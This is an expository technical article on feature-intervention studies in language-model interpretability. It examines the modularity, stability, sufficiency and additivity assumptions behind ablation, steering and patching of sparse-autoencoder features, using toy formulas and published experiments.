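# Modularity, stability and sufficiency: the assumptions behind feature-intervention studies, and when they fail

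## What a feature-intervention study does and what it assumes

In a feature-intervention study, a researcher runs a trained language model on a text and changes one internal quantity that seems to represent some property of the text, such as its topic. The researcher then lets the rest of the computation finish and measures how much the output differs from that of an unmodified run. Such experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the behavior of neural networks by their internal computations. Observation can show that an internal quantity rises whenever a text mentions Turkey, but the researcher has to change the quantity to find out whether the model's answer depends on it.

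The reasoning is older than language models. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace it to the philosopher David Lewis, for whom an event E depends causally on an event C when E would have happened had C happened, and would not have happened had C not. In a network the comparison becomes a subtraction. The researcher picks an output measure m and runs the model on an input x while an internal variable v takes its natural value v₁. A second run forces v to some other value v₂. The difference is the indirect effect of v:

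indirect effect = m(x | v = v₁) − m(x | do(v = v₂))

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets rather than observes. Early studies of this kind forced single neurons on or off, but much of the work has since moved to features.

### The activation, the feature and the sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation, h. In a transformer, the design most language models use, h is a running total to which each layer adds two vectors. One comes from an attention part, which moves information between positions, and the other from a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary,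 and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

A single number in h rarely stands for a single property, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations. A feature is a direction taken to stand for one property, with a strength that varies from input to input. Some definitions are stricter than others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) treats a feature as a purely geometric object and leaves its meaning open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that its activation be "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. An advantage of the geometric definition is that it leaves causal relevance for the experiment to test.

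Candidate features usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the language model's activations. Its encoder turns h into a long list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its strength. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the other term penalises the total strength of the features in use, and λ sets the balance between them. Training usually holds every decoder direction at length one. Without that constraint, Barez and colleagues explain, the penalty could fall simply because the strengths got smaller and the directions longer, with no gain in sparsity. For a sense of scale, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without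 Interference?*, used a dictionary of 65,536 features in the middle of a small Google model, with 20 of them active at a time.

The reconstruction is never perfect, so the full bookkeeping for one activation is

h = Σ z_i d_i + error

where d_i is the decoder direction of feature i, z_i is its strength, and the error collects whatever the dictionary misses, together with any constant offset. The dictionary itself is only a proposal about how to divide up the activation. If two properties always occur together in the training activations, Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them.

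The last ingredient is the readout g, the number the researcher uses to measure behaviour. It might be the log-probability of an answer, or the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Zhao prefers this kind of difference to the raw probability of one token because it better isolates the behaviour of interest.

### Ablation, steering and patching on one prompt

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, gave the model Gemma-2-9B the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They then tried ablation, which removes a feature's contribution, usually by setting z_i to zero. They ablated two features in turn, at every token position except the first. One had come top of 39 in a statistical ranking of how closely each feature's activity tracked the behaviour across prompts, and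 removing it barely moved the probability. The other had come 23rd. Removing it raised the probability to 0.403, an increase of about 0.14 in log-probability, although the edit was only a quarter as large. On this prompt, apparently, the feature had been holding the answer back. (Guo and colleagues picked the prompt after their main analysis, as an illustration, so it says nothing about how common such cases are.)

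Steering adds a multiple α of the direction d_i to the activation, often only at the final token position. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability of "Turkish", so steering with a positive α might lower it. This prediction extrapolates from a measurement at a smaller value of z_i to a larger one.

Patching needs a second prompt, such as "In France, people commonly speak". The researcher records z_i on the French prompt and inserts it into the run on the Turkish one. Suppose the readout is the logit of "Turkish" minus the logit of "French", and it is 4 on the Turkish prompt and −4 on the French one. If the patch lowers the readout from 4 to 1, it covers 3 points of the 8-point gap, or three eighths. Barez and colleagues call this fraction counterfactual effect recovery, and they warn that it can exceed 1 or fall below 0, because a patch can overshoot or move the readout in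 the wrong direction.

All of these edits leave the error term unchanged. If the researcher fed the model the reconstruction alone, the output would change for reasons unrelated to feature i. Keeping the error term also means that every edit has the form h → h + δd_i and differs only in the size δ.

| Edit | New value of z_i | Size of the edit, δ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −z_i |
| Mean ablation | its average over reference texts, m_i | m_i − z_i |
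| Steering | z_i + α | α |
| Patching | its value on another prompt, z_i′ | z_i′ − z_i |

With the prompt and the error fixed, the readout is a function g(z) of the strengths z. Adding δ to the strength of feature i changes the readout from g(z) to g(z + δe_i), where e_i is the list with a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else.

The difference between those two numbers supports a fairly narrow conclusion. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a researcher overwrites an activation and the model starts to refuse requests. The result shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will persist under a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training). In most studies, researchers also want to credit the change to feature i in particular, which assumes modularity;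 to predict what other edits would do, which assumes stability; and to drop from the explanation any feature whose edit did nothing, which assumes sufficiency. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, found no paper in their audit with a section stating such assumptions.

### Modularity

Modularity is the assumption that a researcher can change one feature and leave the others, and the way they work, as they were. Formally, when z_i becomes z_i + δ:

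- every other strength z_j at the edited layer and position keeps its value;
- every later quantity still depends on its own inputs by the same rule as before.

Later quantities can take new values, and they must for any effect to reach the output. The neighbouring strengths and the rules must stay the same.

If modularity holds, a researcher can attribute the change in g to feature i. Otherwise, some z_j may have changed along with z_i and caused the change in g. The edit may also have altered how z_j acts, in which case the measured change in g combines the effect of feature i with a change in the effect of feature j.

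The idea comes from causal modelling. A structural causal model describes a system by one equation per variable,

x_i = f_i(Pa_i, u_i)

where Pa_i stands for the direct causes of x_i (its "parents"), u_i for influences from outside the model, and f_i for the mechanism. If the outside influences are independent of one another, the joint probability of all the variables splits into one factor per mechanism:

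p(x_1, …, x_N) = Π_i p(x_i | Pa_i)

An intervention on x_i replaces one factor and keeps the rest. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, write it as

p_do(x_1, …, x_N) = p̃(x_i | P̃a_i) · Π_{j≠i} p(x_j | Pa_j)

with the tilde marking what the intervention has changed. The claim is in the second product, where nothing carries a tilde. In their example, turning on a garden hose affects whether the ground is wet and has no effect on the way in which rain wets the ground. Much depends on this. Without modularity there is no do-calculus, the set of rules by which Pearl derives the effects of interventions from observational data.

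Causal modellers do not take modularity for granted. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) splits it into two conditions: mechanisms do not interact with each other in the undisturbed system, and an intervention changes only the mechanisms it directly affects. Systems that adapt to outside manipulation can violate the second condition. Lange and Kording also report the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's objection that many real systems can usefully be divided into parts even though no physically possible intervention could act on one part alone.

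Modularity holds by construction for single arithmetic operations in a neural network, because a researcher can set any number in the network to any exact value, and editing an activation never alters the weights. Cartwright's worry applies when the researcher intervenes on features. One feature is spread over many neurons, and one neuron carries parts of many features, so overwriting a neuron disturbs all of them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, conclude that ordinary interventions, which replace a variable's mechanism with a new one, cannot isolate a feature. They define a more general operation that takes the old mechanism as input and returns a modified one, such as one that computes the old mechanism's output and then shifts it along d_i. Some families of these operations are well behaved enough to count as ordinary interventions on a new set of variables,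 and for Geiger and colleagues that is what makes features modular. This does not establish that the features in a given SAE dictionary qualify. For Miller and colleagues, the practical requirement is that manipulating one feature should not substantially alter the effects of others.

Modularity does not say that variables act independently of one another. Consider a toy readout with two features:

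g = 2z_1 + z_2 + 3z_1z_2

When both strengths equal 1, g = 6. Ablating feature 1 changes neither z_2 nor the formula, so the system is perfectly modular. The readout falls to 1, a drop of 5. Ablating feature 2 alone brings it to 2, a drop of 4. Ablating both brings it to 0, a drop of 6, although the separate drops add up to 9. The difference arises because the features interact through the product term, which is part of the formula that modularity keeps fixed.

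A researcher who expected 9 was relying on additivity, the further assumption that the effect of editing several features equals the sum of their separate effects. It tends to enter a study unannounced. A statement that one feature "accounts for 40 per cent" of a behaviour presupposes it, since shares are only meaningful if the parts add up to the whole. The notation encourages the slip as well: h really is a sum of features, and it is easy to suppose that the output must be one too. Zhao gives the usual formula for adding effects,

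Δg ≈ Σ (∂g/∂z_j) Δz_j

and notes that it is only a first-order approximation. It can fail when the edit is large enough to change attention patterns or the rescaling that normalisation layers apply to an activation. Measuring the interaction that it leaves out takes joint edits, which many designs do not include.

### Stability

Stability is the assumption that small edits have bounded effects. For feature i there are numbers L and r such that

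|g(z + δe_i) − g(z)| ≤ L|δ| whenever |δ| ≤ r

Here r is how far stability is assumed to hold, and L is how steep the response can be within that range. Stability lets a researcher extend a result from the edits tested to nearby untested ones. It also means that a small error in estimating z_i leads to at most a proportional error about the output.

Read as a bare claim that some L exists, the assumption is nearly free. Guo and colleagues assume that the readout has a continuous derivative with respect to the activation, and they argue that this holds for the four models they studied, from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. In those models everything after the edited layer consists of attention, smooth activation functions and normalisation layers that include a small positive constant to prevent division by zero. A function with a continuous derivative has a steepest slope on any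 bounded stretch, and that slope serves as L. (Some SAE encoders do contain a jump, where a feature switches on only above a threshold. The jump lies between the text and z_i, and stability concerns the path from z_i to the output.)

How informative the assumption is therefore depends on the size of L and whether the researcher knows it. A single edit isn't enough to determine L, because it measures only the average slope between 0 and δ, and the slope may be much steeper over part of that range. A single backward pass gives the derivative at the unedited activation, but this is the slope only at δ = 0. L can also differ between prompts. In the toy readout, the slope with respect to z_1 is 2 + 3z_2, which is 5 on a prompt where feature 2 has strength 1, and 2 on a prompt where feature 2 is inactive.

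"Stability" has another established meaning in this literature. Barez and colleagues list it among their criteria for evaluating interpretability methods, meaning that findings persist when the researcher changes the random seed, the training settings or the phrasing of the prompt. A finding can be stable in that sense even when the readout is highly sensitive to the size of the edit.

### Sufficiency

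Modularity and stability help a researcher interpret an effect. Sufficiency is about what to make of the absence of one. It is the assumption that a feature which matters will show itself:

if feature i matters for the behaviour, then |g(z + δe_i) − g(z)| ≥ ε on the prompts tested

where δ is the edit the study makes and ε is the smallest effect it counts as real. Turned round, this is what licenses the step from "the edit did nothing" to "the feature plays no part". Any study that narrows thousands of features down to a short list of important ones takes that step for every feature it discards.

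"On the prompts tested" must be made more precise, because an effect may appear on only some of them. Barez and colleagues propose a suitable measure, behavioural coverage, which is the fraction of prompts on which the absolute effect is at least τ (the equivalent of ε here). They concede that such thresholds may have little theoretical grounding.

The word "matters" is harder to define. If it means only that editing the feature changes the output, the assumption is true by definition and uninformative. Building causal relevance into the definition of "feature" risks the same problem. "Matters" therefore needs a meaning independent of the test result, for example that later parts of the model use the feature to compute the answer. Under that definition, the assumption can be false. A feature might raise g by 3 along one route through the network and lower it by 3 along another, so the model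 uses the feature but editing it leaves g unchanged. A feature might also have strength zero on every prompt in the test set, in which case zero ablation changes nothing and can't affect the output.

Sufficiency's closest relative in causal inference is the faithfulness condition. Lange and Kording describe faithfulness as the assumption that statistical independence between variables reflects the underlying causal mechanisms, and they call it a cornerstone of many algorithms that learn causal structure from observational data. When those algorithms find no dependence between two variables, they infer that no causal link exists, so they fail in the same way when causal routes cancel each other. Sufficiency differs from faithfulness in that it concerns the results of edits rather than patterns in passive observations, and it requires a real link to leave a trace of at least ε rather than any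 trace at all.

"Sufficiency" is also commonly used as the counterpart of necessity, which can cause confusion. Barez and colleagues measure how necessary a set of components is by how much performance the model loses when a researcher ablates the set, and how sufficient it is by how much performance remains when the researcher replaces everything outside the set. Zhao draws the same contrast between methods, saying that ablation suggests necessity and steering suggests sufficiency in a given context. In both cases, sufficiency is a property that an experiment attributes to components, whereas the sufficiency assumption is that the experiment itself is sensitive enough to detect what is there. A feature that produces a behaviour only in combination with ten others is not sufficient for that behaviour, but it can still satisfy the assumption if removing it changes the answer enough for the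 experiment to detect easily.

The other is "causal sufficiency", the textbook term for the absence of unmeasured common causes. In a structural causal model, it means that the outside influences u_i are independent, an assumption Lange and Kording call a modelling approximation or "a convenient fiction". It matters most to researchers with only observational data. A researcher who adds a fixed amount to z_i chooses the size of the edit, so no hidden cause earlier in the network can explain both the edit and the change in g that follows.

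Sufficiency and stability also constrain each other. Stability caps the effect of an edit at L|δ|, and only for edits no larger than r. Sufficiency requires an effect of at least ε from any feature that matters. An edit that the bound covers can therefore reach ε only if

ε/L ≤ |δ| ≤ r

If ε = 0.1 and L = 0.05, an edit smaller than 2 within the range of the bound cannot reach the threshold, however much the model relies on the feature. If r is also less than 2, no edit that the bound covers can reach it. An edit larger than r still might, but stability does not limit the effect of such an edit. A researcher can choose δ with this in mind when steering, but in zero ablation δ is always −z_i, so the prompt determines its value.

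## Why editing one feature also changes others

Modularity requires the other strengths at the edited layer to stay the same when z_i changes. Whether they do depends on where the researcher measures them. The researcher can read them from the code, which is the list of strengths z that the SAE's encoder produced before the edit, or from the activation, which is all that the later layers receive.

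### The code and the activation

Features are independent in the code by construction, because a researcher can overwrite one number in the list without changing the others. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes an edit of this kind, which multiplies the chosen entries of z by a factor α. The new list z′ differs from z only in those entries, so the edited activation h′ is h plus (α − 1)z_i d_i for each chosen feature i. This edit has the same form as ablation or steering.

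Now suppose the researcher passes h′ back through the encoder. The result will generally differ from z′. For each feature j, the encoder computes a score by taking the dot product of the activation with a vector w_j and adding a constant b_j, and it then sets low scores to zero. Adding δd_i to the activation changes the score of feature j by

δ(w_j · d_i)

and this is zero only if w_j is perpendicular to d_i.

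In the simplest case, w_j is the decoder direction d_j. Both d_i and d_j have length one, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is 0.3, adding 2 along d_i raises the linear reading d_j · h by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The entry for feature j in the code is unchanged, but any later computation that measures feature j along d_j receives a value 0.6 higher, as if the text had contained more of property j.

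Later layers may not measure it that way, though. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, trained SAEs on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. When the encoder vectors were free to differ from the decoder directions, features that were often strongly active together tended to have decoder directions with positive cosine similarity. Yet the products w_i · d_j for those pairs stayed close to zero, so the encoder could still distinguish the features. If the language model's own weights have adjusted in a similar way, two features can overlap without disturbing each other. The products w_j · d_i and w_i · d_j can also differ, so an edit to feature i can disturb feature j even if an edit to j does not disturb i. Overlap between decoder directions therefore shows where an edit to one feature could affect another, but researchers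 have to measure the effects at the output to know how selective the edit is.

### How much overlap a large dictionary must have

If all the directions were perpendicular, editing along one would not change the linear reading of any other. But a space of m dimensions holds only m perpendicular directions, and SAE dictionaries usually have many more than that. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the resulting overlap. The argument uses a d × d table G of the directions' dot products, where d, without a subscript, is the number of directions and is larger than m. The entry in row i and column j is d_i · d_j.

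1. Every direction has length one, so each diagonal entry of G is 1 and the diagonal adds up to d. The eigenvalues of G have the same sum.
2. The directions lie in m dimensions, so at most m of the eigenvalues differ from zero.
3. The squares of all the entries in G add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. When at most m numbers share a fixed total d, their squares have the smallest sum if the numbers are equal. Each is then d/m, and the sum is m(d/m)² = d²/m.
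4. The diagonal accounts for d of this. The rest is overlap between different directions.

Therefore

Σ_{i≠j} (d_i · d_j)² ≥ d²/m − d

and dividing by d gives an average of at least d/m − 1 per direction. A small case makes this easy to check. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have cosines of −½ with one another, so each direction has a total squared overlap of ¼ + ¼ = ½, which is exactly 3/2 − 1.

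The dictionary that Miller and colleagues used has d = 65,536 directions in m = 2,304 dimensions. An edit of size 1 changes the reading along the feature's own direction by 1, and for the average feature, the squared changes along all the other directions add up to at least 27.4. If that total is spread evenly over the 65,535 other directions, each cosine is only about 0.02 in size.

A better linear readout does little to solve this problem. Shi and colleagues show that, for evenly spread directions and uncorrelated features of equal variance, the best linear readout cuts the total squared error by a factor of d/m, which would bring 27.4 down to about 0.96. But it does this by multiplying every reading by m/d, so when a feature's strength rises by 1, its reading rises by only 0.035. A method that removes the spill and keeps the signal has to be nonlinear.

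### What thresholds absorb

One cosine of 0.3 adds as much to the sum of squares as 225 cosines of 0.02, but the effects are very different when features have an activation threshold. Suppose each feature starts with a score of zero and becomes active only when its score passes 0.5. An edit of size 2 raises the score of the feature at cosine 0.3 by 0.6, which activates it. The same edit raises each of the other 225 scores by 0.04, so those features stay inactive.

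In many SAEs, the threshold comes from a negative constant b_j followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Shi and colleagues note that the constant that removes small cross-talk also shrinks real signals, so raising the threshold enough to remove large overlaps too would shrink those signals further.

A threshold also doesn't protect a feature that is already active. Its score is above the cutoff, so even a change of 0.04 carries through to its activation. A small change can also activate features just below the cutoff, and there seem to be many of them. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examines pairs of SAEs, one upstream of the other in the same model. Most were TopK SAEs, which keep the K highest scores and set the rest to zero. Across five public pairs, zeroing one upstream feature changed which downstream features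 were selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Before the edit, the nearest unselected feature had typically missed the cutoff by only 0.008 to 0.018 in activation units.

These percentages overstate spill, since an upstream feature may have a legitimate influence on downstream ones, but they do show that a small disturbance is enough to change other features. The share of the change that comes from features switching on or off depends on the kind of threshold. In the TopK pairs, features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in strengths. In a pair with ReLU thresholds, some feature crossed zero in 69 per cent of cases, but such features accounted for only 5 per cent of the squared change. This is because a ReLU feature enters with a strength near zero, whereas a TopK feature enters with whatever score got it selected.

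Real dictionaries do contain large overlaps between features. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how crowded each feature was by its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours. When they retrained the SAE from a different random start, crowded features were more likely to reappear than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. So crowding doesn't look like an accident of training. They also found that a feature and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary were hardly ever active on the same tokens (the median correlation was at most 0.03).

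That last finding fits the measure that Costa and Tolooshams propose in place of plain cosine:

I_ij = (d_i · d_j) × E[z_i z_j]

where E is the average over the data. The overlap between two features that are never active together contributes nothing. As their SAEs trained, the total geometric overlap went up while the total of the squared I_ij fell from its peak. On ordinary text, then, much of the overlap may sit where it does little harm. Steering doesn't respect that arrangement. A researcher who adds d_i where feature j is already active can create a combination that the training text hardly ever contained, and E[z_i z_j] offers no guidance about what happens then. (It describes the reconstruction in any case, and Costa and Tolooshams are clear that it does not establish causal relevance.)

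*Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (Zhou, 2026) models how switching on many features together leaks onto inactive features, and derives a density of switched-on features beyond which spurious activations become unavoidable. The derivation assumes that feature directions are drawn at random. The tests used a vision-language model's features on CLEVR, a set of images of simple coloured objects. They measured leakage geometrically and did not check the output of a text-only language model.

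### Training directions to be almost perpendicular

Miller and colleagues try to reduce the overlap directly. Their theory compares the output that an isolated edit ought to produce with the output it does produce. They assume that the activation is exactly the sum Σ z_i d_i, with no error term. They also assume that the model recovers each strength by the plain linear reading d_j · h, without a threshold, and that one matrix A turns strengths into the quantities that a softmax converts to probabilities. In the ideal output the true strengths z pass through A. In the actual output the readings Gz do, and G differs from the identity matrix I wherever two directions overlap. For an edit of size δ, the expected squared distance between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over features, is at most

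½‖A‖² E‖(G − I)z‖² + ½‖A‖² δ²(d − 1)μ

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any vector and μ is the mean squared cosine between different directions. The first term is a mismatch that exists before anyone edits anything. The second grows with the square of the edit.

The quantity (d − 1)μ is the average squared spill from the crowding argument, so with 65,536 directions in use it cannot fall below 27.4, however well training arranges them. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities never exceeds 2, and the bound's second term alone passes 2 once ‖A‖ times the size of the edit reaches about 0.38. Beyond that point, the bound holds trivially for any dictionary. The bound also guarantees a small mismatch when overlap is low, but does not show that high overlap causes a large one. In a real transformer, the readings also pass through many nonlinear layers, so the theorem gives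 a reason to try lowering μ, but the evidence that this helps has to come from the experiment.

For that, they took an existing SAE and trained it further on mathematical word problems, with a penalty of

λ Σ_{i<j} (d_i · d_j)²

added to the reconstruction loss. Computing this for all pairs would be expensive, so each training step used a random 1,024 features. They then placed the SAE after layer 13 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B and froze its decoder. Next they fine-tuned the language model around it with low-rank adaptation, a cheap method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. Everything passed through the SAE, so there was no error term to preserve. They built four versions, with λ equal to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Overlap fell as λ rose, and all four versions did about equally well on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics.

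For the main test, Miller and colleagues found 12 features that they interpreted as male first names and chose 30 word problems with a male character. Wherever the original name's feature was active, they set it to zero and inserted another name's feature at a strength of 200. They tried every ordered pair of names on every problem, which gave 3,960 cases. If the edit changed only the name, the model should write the new name, drop the old one and still solve the problem.

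All the versions dropped the old name almost every time. The new name appeared in 62.2 per cent of cases without the penalty, and this share rose with each increase in λ, reaching 74.9 per cent at the strictest setting. The penalty made no significant difference to how often the model solved the problem. This is weaker evidence of isolation than it may seem, because the arithmetic never depended on the name, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. A harder test would be to edit something the solution uses.

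They also tried to measure interference more directly, in two ways. The first was the length of the longest sequence of tokens that the edited and unedited answers share in order, as a fraction of the unedited answer's length (higher is better). The second was how much the distributions of active features in the two answers differ, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better).

| Penalty λ | Shared token sequence | Divergence in features used |
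|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty does best on both measures, but by small margins, and its confidence interval for the shared sequence overlaps with that of the version without a penalty. The two milder penalties look worse than no penalty, which shouldn't happen if interference simply followed overlap. The SAE with the strictest penalty also used only about two thirds as many features as the one without a penalty, so some of the gain may come from less crowding among fewer features.

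In a repeat on Llama 3.2 1B, the new name also appeared more often under stricter penalties. With animals in place of names, the strictest version solved 72.5 per cent of the problems after the swap, compared with 62.8 per cent without the penalty. The new animal appeared at similar rates in both.

None of these figures describes the original Gemma. Even the version with λ = 0 had been trained to run on the SAE's reconstruction, and in the others the language model had adapted to a dictionary that the researchers had altered to separate its features. The experiment is evidence that one can build a model whose features are easier to edit separately. Someone steering an off-the-shelf model with an off-the-shelf SAE doesn't get this benefit, and can't use these results to estimate how much their edits change other features.

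### When one concept has no single feature

Unlike in the cases so far, the dictionary often has no single feature to edit for a concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using a task with a known answer, naming the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L", an example of feature splitting. Splitting does little harm if the goal is only to label features, since both are easy to recognise. But zeroing one of them removes "starts with L" from only some words, and removing it from all of them means suppressing both, which brings in the complications of joint suppression. A split may also leave no feature for the general concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example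 of "punctuation marks" splitting into commas, periods and question marks, although the model's behaviour may depend on the general category.

Absorption is harder to spot. In another of the Gemma SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S". It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction that a separately trained classifier used to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But the "short" feature was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. The effect was no longer significant when they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's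 direction before ablating it.

On the word "short", zeroing the "starts with S" feature does nothing because its strength is already zero. Zeroing the "short" feature removes the information about the initial letter, but also everything else the feature represents about the word, so neither edit isolates the concept.

The SAE's training objective causes this. Suppose a general property has direction p and a specific one has direction c, where p and c are perpendicular and of length one, and the specific property never occurs without the general one. When both are present at strength 1, the activation contains p + c. An SAE with a separate feature for each would use two strengths of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature with direction (p + c)/√2 gives the same reconstruction at strength √2, about 1.41, and so incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial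 data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, where one feature occurred only alongside another, and the SAE learned this solution.

The combined direction has a cosine of 0.71 with p. Four features in 50 dimensions can all be orthogonal, so crowding does not cause this overlap. Because of the overlap, a researcher who wants to remove c and keep p must both set the combined feature to 0 and raise the general one from 0 to 1.

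Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and their results suggest that changing an SAE's size or sparsity won't eliminate it. Newer methods change the training instead. *Tree SAE* (2026) has the SAE learn a hierarchy of features, and *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty meant to gather shared meaning into one feature. The derivation behind that penalty assumes a condition that held for 88.1 per cent of 4,555 absorption pairs. This result tests the derivation but doesn't measure how much absorption remains in a trained SAE.

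Measurement has advanced more slowly. *Tree SAE* still uses the first-letter task, counting a concept as split when one more feature raises a classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03. A word's first letter is easy to check, but a concept like deception has no answer key, and rates measured on letters may not carry over to it. Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE can do well on standard evaluations while splitting a feature of the network into several, so those scores are no substitute for measuring splitting directly.

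Even without splitting or absorption, the choice of direction can be partly arbitrary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starts. Many features appeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group of unstable features almost never reappeared. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in each run, but each run divided that region differently. A researcher who edits an unstable feature is therefore using a direction that another run would probably not have found. The practical damage may be limited, though, because removing unstable features worsened the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for how rarely unstable features are active.

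## Whether the effects of several edits add up

Even when modularity holds, the effects of two edits may not add up. Take the toy readout g = 2z_1 + z_2 + 3z_1z_2, with both features equal to 1. Setting z_1 to zero lowers g by 5 and setting z_2 to zero lowers it by 4, but setting both to zero lowers it by only 6, not 9. Measuring this difference takes four runs of the model: one unedited, one with each edit alone, and one with both.

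### The interaction between two features

Write g(1,1) for the readout when both features are present, g(1,0) and g(0,1) when only the first or only the second is present, and g(0,0) when neither is. The pairwise interaction is

I = g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0)

This is the effect of adding the first feature when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. If the effects add up, I is zero. In the toy readout the four values are 6, 2, 1 and 0, so I = 3, the coefficient of the product term.

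Rearranging the formula shows that the same interaction looks different depending on where the researcher starts:

- joint gain, starting with neither feature = sum of the separate gains + I
- joint loss, starting with both features = sum of the separate losses − I

A single neuron can act as an AND gate by computing ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so I = 1. Starting with both inputs off, switching on either one leaves the output at 0, but switching on both raises it to 1, so the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects (super-additive). Starting with both inputs on, switching off either one lowers the output by 1, and so does switching off both. The separate reductions add up to 2, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum (sub-additive). An OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is on,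 has I = −1 and shows the opposite pattern.

| Gate and starting point | Each edit alone | Sum | Both edits | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, switched on from neither | 0 | 0 | +1 | super-additive |
| AND, ablated from both | −1 | −2 | −1 | sub-additive |
| OR, switched on from neither | +1 | +2 | +1 | sub-additive |
| OR, ablated from both | 0 | 0 | −1 | super-additive |

This matters when patching between a clean prompt, where the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted one, where it doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying corrupted values into the clean run one at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate. Copying clean values into the corrupted run does the reverse. They add that AND-like patterns can come from components in series, such as an attention head that depends on an earlier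 one, and OR-like patterns from parallel backups.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for both patterns in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to work out which of two named people receives something. They edited connections between components rather than editing features. They labelled a connection AND if only the corrupted-into-clean method found it, OR if only the clean-into-corrupted method found it, and ADDER if both did. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the shift in the model's output. Removing two AND connections shifted the output about as much as removing one, whereas removing two ADDER connections shifted it much more than removing one. Removing a single OR connection shifted it little, but the labelling nearly guarantees that, since a connection was labelled OR only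 if the corrupted-into-clean method, which resembles ablation, had missed it. Most of the AND gates joined components with different functions, and almost all the OR gates joined components with the same function.

### Selective edits and additive edits

Additivity is different from selectivity, the degree to which editing a feature changes its own concept and no other. Selectivity depends on how the readout for concept j responds to feature i, ∂g_j/∂z_i, while additivity depends on whether one feature changes the response to another, ∂²g/∂z_i∂z_k. Either derivative can be zero when the other is not.

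Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured both in the same models. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar with random choices, each with known values for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They controlled how often two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occurred together by repeating some sentences more often in training. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and for each concept value they picked the feature whose activity correlated with it most.

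Most of these features were informative about only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over many features (a classifier needed about ten before its performance levelled off). Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective, and thought any failure would come from moving the target concept too little.

They steered by setting a feature to five times its highest strength in the training data, keeping the SAE's error term. To measure the effects, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's final layer and recorded the change in its logit for each concept value. Their selectivity score divides a feature's effect on its own concept value by the sum of its effects on the values of all the other concepts, ignoring signs. A score of 1 means the side effects together are as large as the intended effect. A second score, independence, divides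 the effect of a concept's own feature on that concept by the summed effects of the other concepts' features on it.

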